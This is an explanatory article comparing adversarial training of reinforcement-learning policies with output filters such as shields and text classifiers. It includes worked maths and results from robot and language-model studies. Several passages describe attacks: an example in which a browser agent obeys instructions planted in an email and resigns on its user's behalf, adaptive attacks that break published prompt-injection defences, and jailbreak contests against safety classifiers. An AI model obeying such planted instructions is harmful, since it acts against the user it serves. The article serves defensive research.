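# Training reinforcement-learning policies against attacks, compared with filtering their outputs

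## Policies, perturbed inputs and the two places to defend

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so as to score higher. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what a system observes to what it does. Such policies steer walking robots, play Go and operate web browsers. A change to the input, called a perturbation, can make any of these policies act badly even when nothing else has changed. Developers have two main defences. Adversarial training puts an attacker into the training process so that the policy learns to act well on perturbed inputs. An output filter is a separate component that checks what the policy is about to do or say, without changing the policy itself.

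### The training loop

At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings or the text of a web page, and picks an action. The environment, real or simulated, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates what just happened. A walking robot might receive a reward for keeping to the speed its operator commands, and none after a fall.

Training tries to raise the return, which is the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

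R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here τ is the run, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible action given an observation. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely, then uses the new policy to collect the next batch.

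A policy's own actions determine what it trains on, so it gets a lot of experience with the situations its usual actions lead to and little with any others. An attacker can exploit this lack of experience.

### From a changed input to a wrong action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in caves and tunnels, and it rarely failed in the field. The researchers trained a second network to make the robot fall. This network could falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3° and issue speed commands of up to half a metre per second, but it had to change both gradually. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in the laboratory, where the researchers stopped the test early to protect the hardware.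 It stayed up when tilt errors were limited to 2°, and neither the false tilt nor the commands alone could topple it within the permitted ranges. An error of 3° is realistic, since the robot's own estimator was off by almost that much at its worst on an ordinary indoor walk.

For an agent that works in text, the observation is whatever it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a browser agent that clicks and types on its user's behalf. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and resigns for the user instead of writing the reply. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants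 instructions in material a language-model agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. The robot's attacker had a limit measured in degrees, but an email has no such natural limit, which makes it much harder to say in advance what the agent should withstand.

Both systems act many times in a row, and each wrong action changes what comes next. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows this with four simulated robots on an eight-by-eight grid. All four run the same policy, and each observes only nearby cells. A slightly altered observation turns one robot into another's path, the second has to wait, and soon the team jams. The share of robots reaching their goals fell from 95.8% to 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings.

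Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the simplest calculation of such failures in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the worse the models did on later turns, though models that reason at length before answering mostly did not show this effect. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the general mechanism is that an early mistake leads the agent into situations it would not otherwise have met, and it makes its later decisions there.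 Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), treats independent compounding as useful only as a null model, because long runs tend to either end well or go badly wrong.

An attacker deliberately breaks the independence assumption by choosing when to strike. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can lose nearly all the information in its observations on open ground and still recover, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. Average error rates under random noise are therefore a poor guide to what a well-timed attack can do.

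### Where the defences sit

Adversarial training changes the policy's weights before deployment by including perturbed inputs in the training loop. The deployed policy needs no extra component at run time. OpenAI used this method on the Atlas agent, training new versions against attacks that had beaten the old ones. It also kept monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

An output filter acts after the policy has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. In robotics it is often a safety shield, which blocks an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one. For a language model it is typically a second model that withholds answers it has flagged. The policy itself still makes the bad choice every time. In the email case, a filter that stops the resignation letter prevents the worst outcome, but the user still has no out-of-office reply. An agent that had learned to ignore the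 planted email would have written one. The filter's practical advantage is that a developer can add it without retraining the policy.

Cleaning the input is separate from both training the policy and filtering its outputs. The developer removes noise from a sensor reading, or detects an altered observation and discards it, before the policy acts on it. Schott and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that discarding works only where the system can safely skip a decision. Studies of language models often use "detector" or "filter" for components on either side of the model, so it helps to check which side an author means. Ahmed adds no denoiser in front of the sensor and changes only the training, so any gain must come from the training.

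Another option is to change how the policy's estimates turn into an action. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that tracks every state that could be the true one given its history, then picks the action with the best worst case across those states. On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, this rule accounted for most of the robustness, and training on attacked data without it did about as well as ordinary training. These are toy problems, and the rule adds computation to every decision and can be overcautious when no attacker is present. Still, the result is a reason not to credit training with robustness that comes from another part of the system.

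### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return. Adversarial training looks for the policy that maximises return under the worst allowed perturbation:

π* = arg max_π min_{ξ ∈ B} E[R(τ)]

In this formula, ξ is the attacker, B is the perturbation set (all the changes an attacker may make), and E is the average over many runs. The inner problem is to find the attacker in B that gives a fixed policy its lowest return. The outer problem is to change the policy to raise that lowest return.

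Suppose a robot can cross a bridge for a return of 10 or take a detour for a return of 8. The worst allowed perturbation tips it off the bridge, reducing the return to 0, but only slows it on the detour, reducing the return to 6. Ordinary training produces a policy that takes the bridge, while adversarial training produces one that takes the detour. The detour policy earns two points less when there is no attack.

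Nobody solves either problem exactly for a neural network. A common approach alternates between training the attacker against the current policy and training the policy against the attacker. Another approach needs less computation. It computes a fresh perturbation for each observation by following the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. Ahmed takes five such steps to approximate the worst case in one part of the recipe. Ahmed computes the perturbations for the attacked training inputs against a frozen copy of the original policy, because in early experiments an attacker updated along with the policy pushed it towards a rigid rule that no longer explored. Such compromises are normal, and they mean that "worst" in the formula stands for the worst perturbation the search found. A weak search during training can leave the policy vulnerable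 to a stronger one afterwards.

The size of B matters as much as the search. According to the 2024 survey, training with an extremely large set can end in a useless policy that gives every action the same probability. If the attacks are too strong, the agent may never complete the task and so get no reward to learn from, and if they are too weak, it learns nothing about resisting them. In the bridge example, strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take a detour where one exists. Where the bridge is the only way across, the attacks have to leave some way of crossing it.

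### Four measurements

To judge a defence one needs four figures, and studies often leave one out.

The first measure is clean performance, which is how well the policy does when nobody attacks it. Without it, a robot that never moves would count as robust against falling. The second is performance under the attack used in training, which shows whether the training worked at all. The third is performance under unseen attacks, which are of a kind, or from an attacker, not used in training the policy. The fourth is the compute or data used, measured in training steps, simulated experience or collected attacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that adversarial training typically needs substantial computing resources.

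Robot studies usually report the share of tasks the policy completes, where higher is better, while language-model studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker gets what it wants, where lower is better. Averages across attacks can be misleading because a real attacker would use the most damaging one. In Ahmed's grid world, the original policy, which had only ordinary training, averaged 73.3% across the 21 attack settings but scored 2.5% in the worst of them. After adversarial training, the worst-case score rose to 59.2% and clean success rose slightly to 96.7%.

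*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four measurements for robot arms that follow spoken-style instructions using camera images. The paper does not present these policies as trained by reinforcement learning, but the pattern also applies to policies that are. The attack is a printed or digital patch that appears in the camera's view, and the defence retrains the vision part of the network on patched images. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed.

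| Policy and tasks | Clean | Patch attack used in training | Same attack, re-optimised against this policy | Different attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks, original | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks, retrained | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 | – |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks, original | 79.2 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks, retrained | 77.2 | 60.4 | – | 2.8 |

Retraining barely reduced clean performance, but the robustness it added was narrow. On the long tasks, the retrained policy lost over half of its gain once the attacker optimised new patches against it. On the goal tasks, retraining gave almost no protection against an attack that disrupts the model's attention. A different training recipe held up against that attack, at 73.0%, so the failure came from what the first recipe had covered. Retraining took 50,000 steps for each set of tasks. In tests with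 a physical arm and printed patches, average success fell from 68.0% clean to 20.3% under attack, and retraining raised it to 48.5%.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one the attacker prepares in advance and does not revise after seeing how the defended system responds. A published list of malicious prompts is the usual example. An adaptive attacker tries an attack on the defended system, then revises or retrains the attack based on the result.

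A static attack may fail because the policy has become robust, or because the attack was built for an earlier policy's weak spots and misses those of the new one. Only an attacker who searches again can distinguish the two, so the re-optimised column in the table is stronger evidence than the one before it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this kind of renewed search to twelve published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

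Training on a fixed list of attacks has the same problem. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 contestants who knew how the defences worked tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The organisers later replayed contest entries against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and 32% succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks. This was still a static test, because none of the emails had been written to target Meta SecAlign, and an attacker able to practise on the model could well do better.

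Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image classifiers that training gives meaningful robustness only when the perturbations are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack that the optimisation covered. A small experiment by Shi and colleagues shows this second limit. They trained an attacker to topple a simulated walking robot with sideways pushes from one side only, then retrained the robot's policy against it. A new attacker that could push from either side toppled the robot again, and tended to push from the side missing in training.

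Their retrained ANYmal policy did much better, though the learned attacker had appeared in only 5% of its training runs. In an adaptive test, new attackers trained from scratch against the improved policy could not make it fall even with tilt errors of up to 5°, in simulation or on the real robot. Its average error in keeping to the commanded speed changed by less than a hundredth of a metre per second. This does not prove that no successful attack exists, and the new attackers used the same kinds of perturbation as the one in training.

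## Filters placed after the policy: action shields and text classifiers

Shi and colleagues made the ANYmal robot harder to topple by retraining its policy. An output filter would have left the policy unchanged and checked its actions instead. The two main kinds of output filter are shields, which check a control policy's actions, and classifiers, which score a chat model's text for harmful content. They differ most in what happens after they block an output. A shield can substitute another action, but a text classifier can usually only return a refusal.

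### Shields for control policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank, where the policy opens and closes an inlet valve and is trained to save energy. Up to 1 litre leaves the tank each second, and between 1 and 2 litres enter each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

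The developer writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). The overflow rule is G(level < 100). The rule for a closing valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

which means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the water flows. It finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rules whatever the flows do, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to such a state. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, for example, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while none left. A check on the current water level alone would come too late.

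When the policy picks a forbidden action, the shield substitutes a safe one. If the policy ranks its options, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe option. The shield works on a finished policy with no further training. A developer can also run the shield during training, but then it has to stay on afterwards, because the policy may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaced.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it forbids an action only if the model of the environment allows some course of events that ends in a violation. The shield still blocks some harmless actions, such as opening the valve at 95 litres when hot water is leaving as fast as cold water enters. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but in its experiments the shielded agents scored at least as well as the unshielded ones. Building each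 shield for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car took two seconds or less on a desktop computer, but these problems are small. The tank's game has 602 states.

The main drawback, according to the paper, is that someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build the model from data instead. They sample what happens after each action, put a margin of error around each estimated probability, and construct the shield for the worst case within those margins. With high confidence, the shield keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen limit. As samples accumulate, the margins narrow, so the shield allows more actions and the policy's return recovers.

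When safety means keeping the probability of reaching a bad state below a limit, a shield that checks each action separately can allow too much total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. In the example, a shield allows two actions in successive states, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit, which is 10%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by giving each run a risk budget and tracking how much remains.

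How much return a shield costs depends on how often it steps in and how bad the replacement is. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this as a bound:

|V_shielded − V| ≤ ηΔ / (1 − γ)

V is the expected return, η is the highest chance of an override at any step, Δ is the most that one override can change the reward at that step, and γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99 and overrides occur on 1% of steps, each losing at most 1 point (invented figures), the return falls by at most 1 point. For comparison, a policy that earned 1 point at every step would have a return of 100. The bound includes only the reward lost at the moment of the override, so it understates the loss when a replacement action sends a robot down a much longer route.

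A shield can greatly reduce a policy's return if the backup controller that takes over when it intervenes is poor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports results on two versions of a pole-balancing task. On the first, the shielded policy was perfectly safe and earned a return of 200, the same as an unshielded method. On the second, it was again perfectly safe but earned only 30.7. One unshielded method, which penalises unsafe behaviour during training, earned 171.0 on the second version and was safe 81% of the time, and another earned 152.0 and was safe 98% of the time. The paper attributes such differences largely to the quality of the backup controller.

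### When the shield relies on false readings

A shield needs accurate information about the system's state. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, on the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the policy received only the picture on the screen, while the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. An attacker who altered the picture would have misled the policy without affecting the shield. Real robots rarely have a second, trustworthy source of state information. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) finds that a shield that allows for misread states can keep an agent out of unsafe states more often than one designed for perfect perception.

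*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents an action filter for readings that an attacker may have shifted by up to ε. The filter computes every state the system could be in, given the reading, and allows an action only if the system could still stay safe whichever of those states it is in. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the best worst-case outcome. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera, an attack on the images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. The filter kept it on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds of computation per step. In another simulation, a vehicle located itself by its distance from landmarks. A standard filter that treated the perturbed distances as accurate let the vehicle leave the safe area, whereas GUARDIAN kept it inside on every run shown. The developer has to know ε in advance, and the preparatory computation grows exponentially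 with the number of quantities that describe the state. The controllers in these tests were also simple hand-written rules, so the tests do not show how well the filter would work with a learned policy.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested an action filter on a policy trained by reinforcement learning to keep delivery drones apart by speeding them up or slowing them down. The simulated attack falsified satellite positioning by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second in speed, to hide approaching conflicts. The filter worked out the most dangerous traffic consistent with the readings, checked each action against a formula combining distance and closing speed, and replaced any that failed with the nearest action that passed. It hardly changed the number of near-collisions, defined as two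 drones coming within 100 metres of each other. At its most cautious setting, it overrode almost every decision when positioning errors were small, but safety still did not improve.

Zongo and Wei explain that the formula covers only the next second, while the policy had learned manoeuvres that take many steps, which the overrides interrupted. They then gave the policy the same worst-case traffic as input and let it choose the action. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. The policy responded well enough once its input showed the danger. With accurate positioning, however, correcting the input raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Both methods took negligible time to compute compared with the one second between decisions. The action filter's one remaining advantage is a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy's behaviour, which a regulator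 might require. Zongo and Wei caution that a safety formula learned together with the policy could do better than their hand-designed one.

### Add-on defences that do more harm than the attack

The loss of clean performance in the drone study is mild compared with some that Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) report in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark for attacks on reinforcement-learning policies and defences against them. They trained six agents, using three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on a lunar-landing game and a highway-driving simulator, and ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. Every defence in the benchmark changes the observation before the policy receives it, so none is an output filter, but they appeal for the same reason, because a developer can add them to a finished policy.

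The table gives each agent's return across a range of attack strengths, divided by its return with no attack and no defence. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the return fell below zero. FGSM attacks take one step along the policy's gradient, and PGD attacks take several.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Rounding observations | Clipping outliers | Attack detector |
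|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lunar landing, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The attack did not lower the score of the highway agent in the last row. Averaging the agent's observations cut its score by almost half, and the detector cut it by more than four-fifths. The detector replaces each observation it flags with the last one it accepted, so a false alarm leaves the policy acting on old information. Averaging recovered some of the return that the lunar lander lost to PGD, but this gain may be overstated because the benchmark's attacks follow the policy's gradient without accounting for the defence. Since the same add-on can help one agent and badly harm another, a developer has to measure its effect on clean performance for each policy.

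### Classifiers for text

No formula separates harmful text from harmless text, so *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of permitted and restricted topics, called a constitution. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model generates questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, add known attack techniques and a pool of harmless conversations, and train the classifiers on the result.

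A system built at Anthropic has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer without giving the user a safe alternative.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered prizes of up to $15,000. The participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. In more than an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product.

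A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. For automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate per attempt from 86% to under 5%. The evidence for robustness against determined human attackers and the evidence for low overhead come from different versions of the system.

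*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-stage filter on a chat model. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it writes. The probe uses very little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges the answer together with the question that prompted it. The final decision combines the two scores. Human testers attacked the system for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. One weakness is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the direction of the change is clear.

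The new system's classifiers use 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's. In a month-long trial on live traffic, they flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than the first comparison suggests. Some of the flagged queries may have deserved a refusal, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate in that traffic. This average also doesn't show how false alarms vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so the filter inconveniences chemistry students more than most users.

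### The case for filters and the case against

A developer can update a filter without retraining the policy. When the list of restricted topics changes, Anthropic's researchers can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and train new classifiers while leaving the chat model unchanged. Retraining the chat model might alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

Another advantage of a filter is that it can be inspected separately from the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues could prove properties of their shield without analysing the policy's network. Nobody can prove as much about a text classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues could run theirs on a month of real traffic and count what it would have refused.

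A filter that uses only inputs and outputs can also be added to any policy. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers built from a small model to guard a larger one. The designs that use the least compute are harder to transfer. The 2026 probe, for example, depends on the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

However, as in the resignation email example, a filter can stop a wrong action but often cannot supply the right one. The water tank is an easy case because closing the valve is nearly always acceptable. The drones had a safe action available at almost every step, according to the filter's formula, but choosing it still did not prevent near-collisions. Adaptive attackers have defeated both filters and trained policies, so both defences need repeated testing.

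Sharma and colleagues offer a limited comparison of filters with training. On a sample of prompts from their testers, attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary harmlessness training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. This is strong evidence for filters over ordinary harmlessness training, but it doesn't show how filters compare with adversarial training, in which the model would have been trained against attackers like these.

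### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives 1,000 tasks, and attackers plant instructions in 50 of them. Without a defence, they hijack the agent in 20 of those 50 tasks (40%), and the agent completes the other 980.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are hijacked. A filter that catches 90% of hijackings stops 18 and lets 2 through. The 18 users are safe, but their tasks remain undone. If the filter also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 980 tasks, it blocks about 10 of those, so blocking leaves about 28 tasks unfinished in total.

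Now suppose that adversarial training cuts the hijacking rate from 40% to 4%. That also leaves 2 hijackings, but the agent may complete the 18 tasks that the filter would have stopped. However, the training lowers performance on tasks that nobody hijacks. If it makes the agent fail 2% of them, about 20 go unfinished.

| Defence | Hijacked | Unfinished | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 980 |
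| Filter | 2 | 28 | 970 |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 20 | 978 |
| Both, if failures are independent | 0.2 | 32 | 968 |

Training does slightly better than the filter here. The two would tie if training made the agent fail 2.8% of tasks. The result also depends on the number of attacks. If attackers target 5 tasks in 1,000 instead of 50, the filter leaves about 12 tasks unfinished, nearly all because of false alarms, while training still leaves about 20 unfinished. When attacks are rare, the choice depends mostly on whether the filter's false-alarm rate is lower than the drop in clean performance that training causes.

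The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate also depends on whether the rate applies to each action or to a whole task. If it applies to each action, a harmless task of 20 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the alarms are independent. A rate that is low enough for chat answers can therefore be too high for an agent that takes many actions per task.

With both defences in place, an attack has to get past the training and then past the filter. The chance of that is

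P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(filter fails, given that training has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is the filter's usual 10% miss rate. The hijacking rate is then 4% × 10% = 0.4% of attacked tasks, or 0.2 tasks out of 50. But attacks that still work after training may be unusually well disguised, and the same disguise may work on the filter. If the filter misses half of these attacks, 1 hijacking gets through; if it misses all of them, 2 get through and the filter prevents no hijackings. An attacker who can practise on the combined system will look for these shared weaknesses.

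Two defences are less likely to miss the same attacks if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on attempted jailbreaks. The scores from their probe, which reads the chat model's activations, agreed less with those from a separate text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute. The test used stored attacks, so it does not show how often both classifiers in the pair would fail together against someone searching for an input that evades both.

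Unlike their failure rates, the numbers of tasks the two defences leave unfinished roughly add up. In the example, the agent with both defences leaves about 32 tasks unfinished, more than with either alone. That loss is worth accepting if a hijacking means a stolen password, but not if it means a badly worded calendar entry.

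## Simulated robots trained against a learned attacker

The worked comparison assumed that training could cut hijackings from 40% of attacked tasks to 4%. For robot policies, the obvious way of training against attacks did not come close to that at first. Several research groups had borrowed a method from image classification, where developers add perturbed images to the training data. The groups perturbed some of a policy's sensor readings during training and let the usual algorithm learn from the result. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem, tested this method against strong attacks and found that it often ruined the policy. A year later, a team with the same two lead researchers used that definition to build a method in which the attacker learns alongside the policy,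 described in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

### False readings of a true state

The 2020 paper's first example is a car that finds its position by satellite. If the reported position is wrong, the car plans a route that would be safe from there but drives it from its actual position, and may hit a wall. The error affects the car and the wall only through the car's actions.

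The state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, expresses this mathematically. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. The SA-MDP adds a perturbation set B(s) for every true state s, which contains the readings an attacker may show the policy in that state. Each step then goes as follows:

- The environment is in the true state s.
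- The attacker picks a reading ŝ from B(s).
- The policy picks action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
- The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns the reward R(s, a, s′).

The policy's choice depends on ŝ, but the consequences depend on s.

For robots, B(s) is usually a box around the true readings:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i}

The attacker can shift every joint angle and speed at once, each by up to ε. The experiments rescale the readings first so that the same ε works for both angles and speeds.

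### What happened when researchers simply added perturbed readings

Zhang and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots with the PPO algorithm. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two legs and moves in a plane, and Humanoid has a full body described by 376 numbers. During training, the researchers perturbed the readings on none, half or all of the steps. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any of five attacks.

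| Robot | Ordinary training | Half of steps perturbed | All steps perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The perturbed policies lost little to the attacks only because they had barely learned to move.

Other training algorithms gave milder but still poor results. With DDPG, which also suits robots, perturbing every step cut Hopper's clean return from 3302 to 973 and its worst return from 606 to 24. A pole-balancing policy kept its perfect clean return of 1000 but earned 82 under attack, less than the ordinary policy's 92. In the Atari game *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, the clean score fell from 21 to 10.1 and the score under attack stayed at −21.

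Part of the problem was probably the attack used for training, which followed the gradient of the value network. This network is trained alongside the policy, and in PPO it estimates the expected return from each state without rating individual actions. The attack therefore searched for readings that made the robot's situation look bad, rather than readings that would make the policy act badly in its true situation. A false reading that suggests the robot is about to fall, for example, might prompt only a harmless correction. Training against such an attack distorts the policy's data without preparing it for attacks that trigger bad actions.

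That explanation does not fully explain the collapse in clean performance, which was not inevitable. The 2021 team trained a Hopper policy on attacks of the same family, and the policy kept a clean return of 2755, compared with 3167 for ordinary training. But its worst return was 291, less than half of the ordinary policy's 636.

### Finding the worst attacker is a reinforcement-learning problem

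A gradient attack picks the most harmful sensor reading for the current step. An attacker who wants the lowest return over a whole run has to plan ahead, perhaps by making the robot lean a little now so that a later error topples it. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that planning such an attack against a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

1. Freeze the policy. Its response to any reading ŝ is now a fixed set of probabilities π(a | ŝ), so it can count as part of the environment.
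2. Treat the attacker as the agent. The attacker observes the true state s, and its action is the reading ŝ that it shows the policy.
3. Work out where this action leads. The policy responds with some action a, and the environment moves from s according to a. Adding up over all the actions the policy might take gives

   p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

   The next state depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, as a Markov decision process requires.
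4. Give the attacker a reward of −r whenever the policy receives r. The attacker's expected reward for showing ŝ in state s is then

The attacker's reward for showing the policy the reading ŝ when the true state is s is the negative of the policy's expected reward, R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′). Every reading outside B(s) carries a very large penalty, so the best attacker never uses one.

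An attacker that maximises its own return in this new problem minimises the policy's return in the old one. Standard theory then guarantees, under mild conditions, that a best attacker exists, that it never needs to choose at random, and that it gives the policy the lowest possible return from every starting state. The policy's expected return V under this attacker satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

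For a small problem, a computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the construction to attackers who alter the policy's actions as well as its readings, and shows that the time to compute the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

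A walking robot has too many states to compute the worst attack exactly, but any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train a neural network to act as the attacker. In the 2021 experiments, this network took the true state and output a shift for each reading, which the program clipped to stay within ε. Training the attacker requires running the policy many times and recording the rewards, but not access to the policy's weights or gradients. The network may miss the worst attack, so the researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe it.

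The learned attacker did more damage to ordinary policies than any earlier attack. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, trains a separate network to estimate how good each action is, then looks for sensor readings that trigger bad actions. It cut the return from 7117 to 489 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and from 5687 to 268 on the four-legged Ant. Both robots nearly stopped moving. The learned attacker made them move backwards, which lowered their returns to −660 and −872.

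### A policy with no network errors can still fail

Neural networks are known to react erratically to small changes in their input. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built a gridworld to test whether smoothing the network would be enough to make a policy safe. An agent moves from a starting cell to a target worth +1 and has to avoid traps worth −1 each. Instead of a neural network, the agent uses an exactly computed table of the best action for every cell, and without an attacker it always reaches the target.

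The attacker may report any of the four cells next to the agent's true one. The agent then takes an action that would be right in the reported cell and steps into a trap. The attacker repeats this for as long as the run lasts, so the agent's total reward has no lower limit. Every entry in the table is correct for the cell it describes, but the policy is vulnerable because it relies on the reported position being exact.

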